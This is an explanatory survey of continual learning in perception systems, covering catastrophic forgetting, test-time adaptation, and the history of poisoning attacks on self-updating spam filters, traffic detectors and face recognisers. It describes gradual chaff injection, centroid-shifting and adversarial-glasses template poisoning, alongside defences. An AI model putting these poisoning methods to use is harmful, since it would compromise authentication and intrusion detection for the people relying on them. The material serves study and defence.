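# Perception systems that keep learning: forgetting, adaptation and poisoning

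## What a perception system that keeps learning has to do

A perception system is a model that turns sensor data, such as images, into labels, detections or identities. Driver-assistance cameras and face recognisers are examples. Engineers normally train such a model on a large set of labelled examples, test it, and release it with its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed. Its accuracy in use depends on how closely the world resembles the training data. When the world changes, engineers can train a new model from scratch on both the old and new data. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), companies tend to do this periodically, even though it takes a lot of computation.

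The alternative is continual learning, also called lifelong learning, which trains one model on data that arrives in sequence, with little or no access to earlier data. It costs less and lets a system respond to conditions missing from the data collected beforehand. Its best-known failure is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier data. This happens because training on new data moves the parameters away from the values that suited the earlier data.

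### A camera in fog

Suppose a driving camera's model has learned only from clear days. The car then drives through fog, later through the night, and then on clear days again.

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) measures the size of the problem on real roads. Its 4,006 images of heavy fog, night, rain and snow were recorded on drives around Switzerland, and professional annotators labelled the pixels as road, sidewalk, person and so on. The usual score for this task is the number of pixels that model and annotator both assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it, averaged over the classes. HRNet, a segmentation network trained on clear daytime streets, scored 80.4% on such streets, 38.4% in fog and 20.6% at night. After training on labelled images of all four bad conditions, the same design scored 74.7% in fog and 65.3% at night.

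The network had enough capacity to learn both clear and adverse conditions. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained it on images of both, it reached 81.2% on the clear streets and 74.8% on the adverse ones. The clear-weather model lacked adverse-condition images, which are slow to label. Annotating one image took 3.3 hours on average, so the 1,600 training images alone took more than 5,000 hours.

Unlabelled images of fog and night cost far less than labelled ones, but in 2021 they helped little. The best of eight methods that adapted a clear-weather model to unlabelled adverse images scored 45.7%, against 38.0% with no adaptation and 47.1% for a model trained on 100 labelled adverse images. By September 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, had raised the score on the same test to 75.7%, though with a much stronger pretrained network. They write that the field still has a gap to close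 with fully supervised training, and they suspect that their method is less effective in severe night scenes, where sky and vegetation are hard to tell apart.

These methods need the adverse images before release, alongside the labelled clear ones, and the resulting model does not change afterwards. Models trained only on clear scenes still lose considerable accuracy in bad weather, according to *Ultra* (2026), a paper on segmentation in such conditions. If a car meets weather its makers did not collect images of, it has to keep using a model that performs poorly or update the model on the road.

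### Distribution shift, with and without labels

Fog is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. If *x* is an image and *y* its correct label, fog changes *p(x)*, the distribution of images, but not *p(y|x)*, the probability of each label given the image, because a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, contrast it with concept shift, where the correct label for the same input changes. For example, road-surface features that indicated "safe" on a dry day may indicate "unsafe" on a wet one. The mix of labels can also change, as when a diagnostic model is moved to a region where the disease is more common. Most research on adapting deployed vision models concerns covariate shift with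 a fixed list of classes, so its results give little evidence of how a camera would handle a kind of vehicle absent from its training.

How the camera can learn from the fog depends on whether anyone labels the foggy frames. If the manufacturer sends them to annotators, the model gets a labelled stream. The manufacturer can then train the model in a data centre, go over the frames many times and mix in stored clear-day images, a technique called replay. Most of the literature on continual learning assumes a setup like this.

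When the car's computer updates the model using the unlabelled frames it is classifying, the process is called test-time adaptation. The computer processes each batch of frames once. It normally has no access to the original training data, and it receives no signal when fog begins. The update relies on the model's own output instead of correct labels, for example by treating its predictions as correct (pseudo-labels).

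Maharana and colleagues point out that forgetting also means something different in test-time adaptation. In labelled continual learning, a model that forgets loses accuracy on earlier training tasks, whereas in test-time adaptation it loses the general competence of the source model, as trained and tested by its makers before deployment. The decision to release the driving camera was based on that competence.

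The order of conditions also matters. The standard benchmark switches abruptly from one condition to the next. Other benchmarks let one condition blend into the next, vary how long each lasts, or bring old conditions back. The clear days at the end of the camera's journey are an example of an old condition returning. A good system would reuse what it knew about clear days instead of learning them again.

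### Task-, domain- and class-incremental learning

Results in continual learning are comparable only if the models were given the same information about the task at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) separates cases where the model is told which task it faces, where it isn't told but doesn't need to know, and where it has to infer the task.

In task-incremental learning, the model is always given the identity of the task. For example, a fog sensor could signal fog to the camera, which could switch to a separate network for that condition. Separate networks forget nothing, so the challenge is to do better than they do by sharing knowledge between tasks. The Swiss images show how much sharing can help. A single HRNet trained on all four conditions scored 75.0%, while four HRNet specialists, with the right one chosen for every image, scored 70.9%.

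In domain-incremental learning, the inputs change but the set of possible answers stays the same, as with the driving camera. The model isn't told which condition an input comes from and doesn't have to work it out. Class-incremental learning adds new answers over time, as when a face recogniser enrols new people, and the model must choose among all the answers it has learned.

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with handwritten digits that arrive in pairs. If a model is told that an image comes from the last pair, it only has to choose between 8 and 9. Without that hint it must choose among all ten digits, even though 8s and 3s may never have appeared in the same round of training. High accuracy with the hint is therefore weak evidence that the model will do well without it.

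### Measuring what the camera forgets

Suppose the camera's model trains on labelled images taken on clear days, then in fog, then at night. After each stage, engineers test it on held-out images of every condition it has trained on so far. The figures below are invented.

| Test images | After day training | After fog training | After night training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 80% | 62% |
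| Fog | – | 85% | 70% |
| Night | – | – | 84% |

Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on condition $j$ after training stage $k$. Chaudhry and colleagues define average accuracy as the mean over all conditions so far:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}$$

Here it is (62 + 70 + 84)/3 = 72%. Forgetting on an earlier condition is the best accuracy the model ever had on it minus the accuracy it has now, and average forgetting is the mean of these losses over the earlier conditions:

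$$F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(\max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}\right)$$

The camera has lost 90 − 62 = 28 points on clear days and 85 − 70 = 15 points in fog, so its average forgetting is (28 + 15)/2 = 21.5 points. The formula uses the best past accuracy because later training sometimes improves accuracy on an earlier task. If accuracy on a task rises from 70% to 80% and then falls to 50%, the model has lost 30 points from its best, but comparing with the starting value would show a loss of only 20.

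Average accuracy can hide all this. A second model that ended with 88% on clear days, 66% in fog and 62% at night would also average 72%, but it would have hardly learned the night task. Chaudhry and colleagues call this failure intransigence and measure it as the gap between the model's accuracy on the newest task and that of a reference model trained on all the data at once. If the reference scored 86% at night, the first model would have an intransigence of 2 points and the second 24. Methods that reduce forgetting often increase intransigence. An older name for this trade-off is the stability-plasticity dilemma, where stability means keeping old knowledge and plasticity means being able to acquire new knowledge.

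When clear days return, the first camera starts at 62%. Drivers would be using a model that scores 28 points lower than the version that passed its release tests, even though those tests covered clear weather.

### Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness

Accuracy on ordinary test images does not measure corruption robustness, which is accuracy under natural damage such as noise, blur or fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard tests for it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of artificial corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made CIFAR-10-C the same way from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

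A model's corruption error for a given corruption, such as fog, is the sum of its error rates at the five severities divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a later network, had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, so it made roughly three quarters as many mistakes on corrupted images as AlexNet. On clean images it made little more than half as many (23.9% against 43.5%). Much of its apparent robustness came from being a better classifier overall, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative version that subtracts each network's clean error before dividing.

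They meant these images for testing only and discouraged training on the corruptions. Researchers in test-time adaptation now feed the images to a model as a stream, with 10,000 images of one corruption followed by 10,000 of the next, while the model updates itself without labels. Some repeat the sequence of 15 corruptions ten times, which makes 1.5 million images. Such streams are easy to reproduce, but the fog in them is computer-generated, so a good score is only indirect evidence of how well a model would handle images from a camera on a foggy road.

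Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. It measures the worst case among changes within a small limit, while corruption robustness measures the average case over a range of natural damage. A model can therefore do well on one and badly on the other.

The usual way to search for that worst case is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard test. The tester first fixes how far any pixel may change. A calculation on the model then shows, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would increase the model's error. The tester moves all the pixels a small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any that have gone past the limit, and repeats. In symbols, one step is

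$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where $L$ is the model's error on the true label $y$, $\theta$ its parameters, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the pulling back into the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ around the original image $x$. The share of images that the model still classifies correctly afterwards is its accuracy under attack.

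That figure is an upper limit, since a better search might find errors that this one missed. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around single images and found no outliers with much larger error, which supports the method but doesn't prove that it is exhaustive. Many published defences have looked strong against one attack and then failed against another designed to defeat them.

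### The vocabulary of attacks

Evasion means altering the inputs to a fixed model to make it err, for example by putting stickers on a road sign so that a classifier misreads it. The stickers don't change the model, so it works as well as before once they are removed. Poisoning means supplying data that makes a model learn something harmful, and the damage stays in the model after the data is gone.

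*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, assigns poisoning to the training stage and evasion to deployment. A camera that learns on the road is trained while it is deployed, so an altered sign can cause an error in the frame where it appears and, through the update that follows, in later frames without the sign.

Poisoning attacks also differ in what they damage. Availability poisoning lowers overall accuracy until the system is useless, and routine monitoring usually reveals it. Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a few inputs chosen by the attacker. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognisers. An accuracy table like the camera's would reveal availability poisoning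 but could look normal with a backdoor in place.

Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the current model, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as its starting weights, and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the answers. Black-box access is often enough for evasion, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. White-box tests are meant to find the worst case, so they assume more knowledge than most real attackers have. When a model keeps learning, an attacker's category can change. Someone who copied the camera's weights on release day starts with white-box knowledge, which becomes grey-box knowledge once the car has updated itself in fog.

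The driving camera has to adapt to fog and night, keep the accuracy and robustness it had on release, and resist attempts to manipulate it through its updates. A frozen model can't forget or be poisoned through updates, but it also can't improve on results like HRNet's 20.6% at night. Any update that might raise that figure can also overwrite something the engineers tested, and strangers on the open road can influence what the camera sees and therefore what it learns.

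## 1989 to 2013: why neural networks overwrite what they learned

Psychologists discovered catastrophic forgetting while testing neural networks as models of human memory. In the 1980s many of them built small networks, called connectionist models, out of simple units joined by adjustable weights. They trained these with backpropagation, which engineers still use to train perception systems. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, then changes the weight to reduce the error.

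### Addition facts and word lists

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a network on the 17 "ones" sums, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it only on the 17 "twos" sums. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of practice on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. The new sums did not contradict the old ones, and two of them, 2+1 and 1+2, were in both sets. Even on these two, the network's answers got much worse in the first rounds.

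McCloskey and Cohen's other experiment compared a network's forgetting with people's. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had asked volunteers to memorise pairs made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually and could still recall about half of it after learning the second. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, with an extra input that indicated which list to answer from. It lost practically all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right. Adding units, changing the learning rate, training longer on the first list and freezing some of the weights did not solve the problem. The network did learn both lists when it was trained on them together.

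*Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reports the same rapid forgetting in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognising them. It also reports that more learning could make a network worse at telling old items from new ones. French describes how this can happen in a network that learns to reproduce its input and treats an accurate copy as a sign of familiarity. After enough items, the network can copy anything, so it treats everything as familiar. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one with knowledge learned in advance, but none solved either problem.

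These early studies used a strict measure, which counted an item as forgotten unless every output unit came close to its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old items. Relearning was often very fast, so some of the old knowledge had survived in the weights. Later work found cases where relearning was slow, and even fast relearning only helps if someone has kept the old examples.

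### The stability-plasticity question

Researchers already knew that new learning disturbed old knowledge in these networks. McCloskey and Cohen thought the effect had received little attention because earlier descriptions made it sound mild or easy to avoid. Its severity was awkward for anyone who took the networks as models of human memory, since people forget gradually. Like people, though, the networks could generalise to new inputs and cope with incomplete ones.

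French attributes both these strengths and the forgetting to storing everything in one set of weights. Because all the sums share weights, what a network learns from one sum can carry over to similar ones, but a change that corrects the answer to a new sum can also spoil the answer to an old one.

The psychologist Stephen Grossberg had already posed the stability-plasticity dilemma for memory in general. The 1989 results showed it as a measurable failure of a widely used training method. A lookup table, by contrast, stores each item in its own slot, so it never overwrites anything but can't produce an answer for an item it hasn't stored.

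Many early remedies made networks more like lookup tables. Grossberg and Carpenter's own networks assigned unfamiliar inputs to new units. French proposed letting only a few units respond strongly to each item, so that different items would share fewer weights. This sparse coding reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many items, but it also made networks worse at generalising. In the ALCOVE network, each hidden unit responds only to inputs near a particular point. Widening the region each unit responds to makes the network generalise more but also forget more.

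### Fast and slow memory

If brains also learn by adjusting connections, people should have the same problem. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that people avoid it by having two memory systems, a theory called complementary learning systems. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and stores knowledge in overlapping patterns, much as a connectionist network does. The hippocampus, a smaller structure deeper in the brain, quickly records new experiences in patterns that hardly overlap. It later reactivates these patterns, partly during sleep, gradually training the neocortex. The theory drew on earlier ideas by the neuroscientist David Marr (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016).

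McClelland and his co-authors illustrated the benefit with a network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they presented the penguin facts alone, over and over, the network learned them quickly but began to treat other animals, and to some extent plants, as flightless swimmers too. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the old ones, learning took longer but hardly disturbed what the network had learned about other species.

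*A complementary systems account of word learning* (Davis and Gaskell, 2009) reviews the evidence from brains. People with damage to the hippocampus can still acquire skills gradually but usually can't retain new experiences. They also tend to lose recent memories more than old ones, as the theory predicts if memories move slowly to the neocortex. The transfer seems to take several years in humans and several weeks in rats. In sleeping rats, hippocampal cells fire again in the same order as when the animal was moving around. Evidence that sleep improves human memory is harder to interpret, because people who slept and people who stayed awake may also differ in how tired they are or what time of day they are tested.

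French also describes a possible case of catastrophic forgetting in animals. Rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They switched back to 40 no faster than they had switched to 8, as if nothing remained of the original training. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could switch quickly between them. Rats have a hippocampus, so a fast memory system evidently doesn't prevent this kind of forgetting in every task.

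For engineers, the theory was an argument for replay; other remedies penalise changes to important weights.

### The 2013 retest

Forgetting then received little attention for several years, even as deep learning revived after 2006. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, tested whether newer networks had the same weakness. They used three pairs of tasks:

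- recognising handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in one order, then in another
- telling positive from negative Amazon reviews for one type of product, then for another
- reviews and digits, two tasks with little in common

For each pair they trained 200 networks, 25 for each combination of four activation functions (formulas that turn a unit's summed input into its output) and two training methods. They chose each network's size and other settings at random. One training method was ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The other added dropout, which switches off a random selection of units for each training example.

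Dropout gave the best results on the old task, the new task and the balance between them for all three pairs of tasks. The choice of activation function had no consistent effect. Earlier work had suggested that networks forget less if their units compete in small groups and only the strongest in each group passes on its signal. On the two sets of reviews, this design with ordinary training did worst of the eight combinations of activation function and training method.

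Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that dropout helped because it works well with larger networks, which have capacity to spare. In an initial test on digits, the best network with dropout had 56% more parameters than the best one without. For the first two pairs of tasks, the best network with dropout was never smaller than the best one without. For the pair that combined reviews and digits, it was usually smaller, but dropout still improved the results, so larger size can explain at most part of the benefit.

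The test also favored the networks. Goodfellow and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking the error on both tasks, which a deployed system without its old data can't do. They then reported the best trade-offs that any of the 25 networks reached during training.

### Forgetting in a model with two weights

A very small model shows that a network can forget a task even when it has the capacity to keep it. The model multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 1, which the starting weights of (0.5, 0.5) fit exactly. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target −0.5.

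| Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), after training on A | 1 | 0.5 |
| (−0.5, 0.5), after training on B | 0 | −0.5 |
| (−0.5, 1.5), never reached | 1 | −0.5 |

On task B the second input is zero, so the second weight has no effect on the error and training does not change it. The first weight falls to −0.5, which makes B correct but drops the output on A from 1 to 0. The network had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (−0.5, 1.5) would have satisfied both, and training on both examples together would have found them. Training on B alone could not, because keeping A correct required raising the second weight.

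The same reasoning applies to models of any size. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two tasks' errors, the lists of how fast each error rises as each weight increases. A small training step of size $\eta$ on task B changes the error on task A by about

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and learning B also improves A. If they point in opposing directions, learning B damages A. If they have no weights in common, the product is zero and this kind of interference disappears.

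If the error in the example is half the squared difference between output and target, and the step size is 0.1, the first step lowers the first weight to 0.4 and the output on A to 0.9. The gradients are then (−0.1, −0.1) for A and (0.9, 0) for B. Their dot product is −0.09, so the formula predicts that the next step will raise A's error by 0.009. The true increase is 0.013. The formula predicts no increase for the first step because A's error was at its minimum, where its gradient is zero.

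The formula leaves out curvature, which is how sharply the error bends upward as the weights move away from the minimum. Once a model has learned the old task well, curvature causes most of the initial rise in error on that task.

### Sharp directions

In 1999, French described "weight cliffs", where even a small change in the weights would ruin earlier learning. His evidence was indirect. In a tiny network, slightly different starting weights could greatly change how long training took. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured the curvature of the error directly. They trained deep networks on one task, found the directions in which that task's error curved most sharply, and checked how much of a new task's update lay along them.

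For a well-trained old task, they write the forgetting as a product:

$$\Delta L_A \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\,\bar{c}$$

Here $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ is the length of the update, $\bar{c}$ is the average curvature over all directions, and $\rho$ is the alignment, which compares the curvature along the actual update with that average. An alignment of 1 means that the update does no more damage than a random one of the same length. In the two-weight model, the alignment, the update length and the average curvature are all 1, so the formula gives an increase of 0.5, which matches the model's final error on A.

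Peng and colleagues found an alignment of roughly 1,000 in deep networks. Nearly 10% of the update lay along the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature, whereas random updates were not concentrated there. The product of gradients explained little of the forgetting and sometimes predicted that performance on the old task would improve. When curvature was included, the prediction accounted for much of the forgetting, especially early in training.

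Peng and colleagues therefore describe training on a new task as implicitly an adversarial attack on old knowledge, although there is no attacker and the training doesn't use the old task's data. The strong alignment appeared even when a network trained on images went on to classify the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the tasks' data can't be the only cause.

Peng and colleagues trace the problem to the weights left by the old task. After training, each layer passes on signals mainly along a few directions, a property called low rank. When the network learns something new, inputs travel forward and errors travel back through these layers, which largely confines the update to the same few directions. The old task depends on those directions too, so changes along them do the most harm. A single-layer network has no other layers to channel its updates. In experiments with linear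 networks, strong alignment between the updates and the old task's sensitive directions appeared as soon as a second layer was added, and it grew with depth.

They tested this explanation by taking a method that already blocked some of the sensitive directions and adding a constraint that keeps updates away from them. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, into ten successive tasks. The constraint reduced the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 8.4 points to 1.4. The updates did not get smaller and the old tasks' average curvature did not fall, so the improvement came from the change in direction. Their proof is narrower than the experiments, covering only linear networks, the first step of new training, and new tasks made by randomly rotating the old inputs.

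For a system that updates itself, the size of a weight change is therefore a poor measure of how safe the change is. At an alignment of 1,000, an update does as much damage as a random update about 30 times as large.

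## 2006 to 2020: the first attacks on systems that updated themselves

Training on new data can damage old knowledge by accident, but an attacker who supplies some of that data can choose how the system changes. Security researchers were studying this problem by 2006, years before continual learning with deep networks became an active field. They worked on spam filters and on intrusion detectors, which watch a computer network for signs of attack. Normal email and traffic keep changing, so engineers retrained these programs on incoming data, which outsiders could supply.

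In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) warned that learning during use could make poisoning easier. A system that learns this way changes its behaviour by design, so an attacker could shape each change, and a gradual attack may be hard to notice. Their taxonomy already distinguished availability attacks from attacks that let intrusions through.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes an availability poisoning attack on the SpamBayes spam filter. The attacker sends emails filled with ordinary words, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. Adding 101 of these emails to 10,000 normal ones, about 1% of the training messages, was enough to make the filter unusable.

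Barreno and colleagues also proposed defences, which they described as speculative. One was to test the system on a set of known intrusions after each retraining. Another was to limit how much the data could influence the model, for example by penalising complicated solutions. This makes the model harder to manipulate, but also slower to learn from legitimate data. The stability-plasticity dilemma is therefore also a security problem, because an attacker can exploit the plasticity that the system needs to learn.

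### Slowly contaminating a traffic monitor

Operators of large networks want to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. One popular detector measures the traffic on every link and applies principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Normal traffic stays close to a few of these directions. The detector raises an alarm when a measurement has a large residual, which is the part that lies outside those directions.

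PCA models variation regardless of its source. An attacker who controls one entry point to the network can add useless, highly variable traffic, called chaff, along the route of a planned flood. At the next retraining, the detector's model of normal variation shifts towards that route, so the flood produces only a small residual.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested this on traffic records from Abilene, a US research network with 12 sites. The detector trained on one week of measurements, taken every five minutes, and monitored the next week. With clean training data, it missed 4% of attacks. It missed twice as many when chaff increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4%, and 24% when the increase was 10%. Using more principal components did not protect the detector.

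A more patient attacker could do better with the "Boiling Frog" method, increasing the chaff a little each week. Each retraining partly shifts the model's baseline to include the previous week's chaff, so the next small increase looks less unusual. Rubinstein and colleagues found that a rise of 5% from week to week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that spreading the attack out greatly reduced the amount of chaff and made the attack only moderately longer. Nelson compared weekly growth rates from 1% to 15%. The faster schedules raised the share of missed attacks within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

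*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) introduced the defence, ANTIDOTE, which replaces PCA with a variant that uses a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. It also sets the alarm threshold differently, because the usual formula would have flagged too much normal traffic with this variant.

Nelson compared the two detectors on all 144 routes through the network. They performed about equally well on clean data. With 10% chaff, the PCA detector got much worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. Even before any poisoning, the normal directions found by PCA lay close to the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, so a flood there was relatively easy to hide. ANTIDOTE removed this weakness too.

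### How fast an attacker can move an average

ANTIDOTE's results come from one network. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) calculates the limit of what any attacker could achieve against a simpler detector. The detector represents each event, such as a web request, as a point. It keeps the mean of the points it has learned from and accepts any new point within a fixed radius $r$ of that mean. It then learns from the points it accepts, much as a camera's perception system does when it trains on its own pseudo-labels.

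An attacker wants the detector to accept a point that lies outside the radius. If the attacker sends that point directly, the detector rejects it and doesn't update. The most effective point that the detector will accept lies on the edge, in the direction of the target. Accepting it moves the mean, and therefore the edge, slightly towards the target, so the attacker can send the next point slightly further out.

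How quickly this works depends on what the detector does with old data. Suppose it started with $n$ points and each new point displaces weight equal to the current mean. The mean $c$ then changes by

$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \frac{1}{n}(x_i - c_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the new point. The attacker's point is always a distance $r$ from the mean, so each one moves the mean by $r/n$. After $i$ points it has moved $i/n$ radii.

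If the detector keeps everything instead, each attack point adds to the mass that later ones have to shift. The steps shrink to $r/(n+1)$, $r/(n+2)$ and so on, and the total distance in radii is

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Rearranging gives $i \ge n(e^{D}-1)$, so the number of points required grows exponentially with the distance. Barreno and colleagues had given the same bound in 2006. With $n = 100$, the two rules compare as follows.

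| Distance the mean must move | Points needed if new data displace old | Points needed if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 100 | at least 172 |
| 3 radii | 300 | at least 1,909 |
| 5 radii | 500 | at least 14,742 |

Keeping all the old data slows adaptation to legitimate changes in the same way. Suppose normal traffic shifts slightly and the detector accepts all the new points. After 300 of them, a detector that displaces old data has closed 95% of the gap between its mean and the new normal, while one that keeps everything and has already stored 10,000 points has closed only 3%. Kloft and Laskov therefore think the slower rule defeats the purpose of learning online.

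Hoping to preserve variety, they also tried a more selective rule that discards the stored point most similar to the new one. In simulations, the attacker's progress was still proportional to the number of points sent. With many dimensions, the selective rule was even less secure than simply displacing the mean.

The calculations so far assume that the attacker sends all the data. If a fraction $\nu$ comes from the attacker and the rest from honest users, the honest points pull the mean back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. When the mean is $D$ radii from its starting point, the attacker's push averages $\nu$ and the honest pull averages $(1-\nu)D$. The two balance at

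$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

In this model, an attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the mean by only about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it three radii would take control of 75% of the data.

The limit depends on the detector continuing to accept honest points. If the mean moves so far that the detector rejects some of them, those points no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that restores an earlier safe state whenever the detector rejects more than a set share of honest points. With a 1% limit on these false alarms, the furthest an attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the mean rises only slightly, from 0.053 to 0.063 radii. Experiments with real web requests and 69 attack instances confirmed that the bounds were close to what an attacker could achieve.

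A more serious limitation is that the calculation assumes the average of the legitimate data never changes. Detectors learn online because that average does change, so the safeguard has to distinguish legitimate drift from an attack. A moving mean is also far simpler than the deep continual learners that researchers began poisoning in 2020, and proofs about when more complex models can be defended came after that.

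### Poisoning a stored face

Face recognition that updates itself works much like the moving-mean detector. When a user enrols, the system stores a template, which is one or more numerical descriptions of the user's face. It accepts a new image if the image's description is close enough to the template. Faces change as people age or grow beards, so some systems add the descriptions of accepted images to the template.

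Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning adaptive biometric systems*, showed that a sequence of fake faces could gradually move a user's template until the attacker could impersonate the user or lock the user out. They attacked a simple PCA-based system with one template per user, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about it. Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013), in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, extended the attack to several templates per user, other matching methods and attackers with less knowledge.

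In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2020) doubted that these attacks would be useful in practice, because anyone able to get such images past a system's checks for a live face could show it a picture of the user instead. The 2013 attack was also easy to notice. After ten injected images, the system rejected the real user more than 90% of the time, and the user would probably enrol again, erasing the attacker's work.

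Lovisotto and colleagues assumed that the attacker has to appear in person, has only one photograph of the victim, and does not want the victim to notice. The attacker wears coloured glasses whose pattern changes how the network describes the face. Over several visits, the accepted descriptions extend the victim's template towards the attacker's face, until the system accepts the attacker without the glasses.

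They simulated this by adding glasses to photographs of 1,000 attacker-victim pairs. An attack succeeded if the system then accepted more than half of the attacker's images without glasses. The table gives the range across three face recognition networks when the attacker knew the network and the update rule but not the stored template.

| How the system compares a new face with the template | After 1 injection attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
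|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the mean | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Distance to the mean, with recent images counting more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Distance to the nearest stored image | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

Giving recent images more weight speeds up adaptation, but in these attacks it also sped up poisoning. Matching against the nearest stored image was even more vulnerable, because the system doesn't average an injected image with the others and immediately starts accepting images similar to it. With a third type of classifier, a support vector machine, the success rate after ten attempts ranged from 71% to 94%. The system's errors on the victim and on other people hardly changed during the attacks, so monitoring ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the poisoning.

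Success within ten attempts fell to around 15% when the attacker had to design the glasses on a different network from the one under attack, with individual combinations ranging from 5% to 30%. Most failures happened because the glasses never produced an acceptable image. These black-box attacks still had some help from the target system, which Lovisotto and colleagues used to tune the method for choosing which image to inject.

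The safeguard based on false alarms would not have helped much, because rejections of the real user barely rose and a phone has no separate set of verified images for measuring them. Lovisotto and colleagues instead used a detector that measures the angle between successive updates and flags pairs that are too closely aligned. Poisoned images have to lead towards the attacker's face, so successive ones lie in nearly the same direction from the centre of the user's template.

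The detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second injection, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's images. But legitimate changes in a user's appearance can also have a consistent direction. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the poisoned updates with more than a million legitimate ones, including images of users with beards or sunglasses or at different ages. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the detector discarded about 7% of legitimate updates and missed about 7% of poisoned pairs for most kinds of change. Both rates rose to as much as 14% for glasses. The test used the original attack, which did not vary its direction to avoid the detector.

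### Face ID's update rules

Lovisotto and colleagues gave Apple's Face ID as an example of a system that updates its template without asking the user. But they tested research networks on photographs, so their results do not show that Face ID can be poisoned. Their simulated systems also kept every accepted image permanently, whereas Apple's *Facial matching security* describes stricter rules.

After a successful match, Face ID may use the new description of the face, if its quality is good enough, for a limited number of further matches before discarding it. If a face narrowly fails to match, Face ID takes another capture and adds it to the enrolled data, but only if the user enters the passcode immediately after the failure. Face ID discards this addition after a limited number of matches, or sooner if the user stops matching against it.

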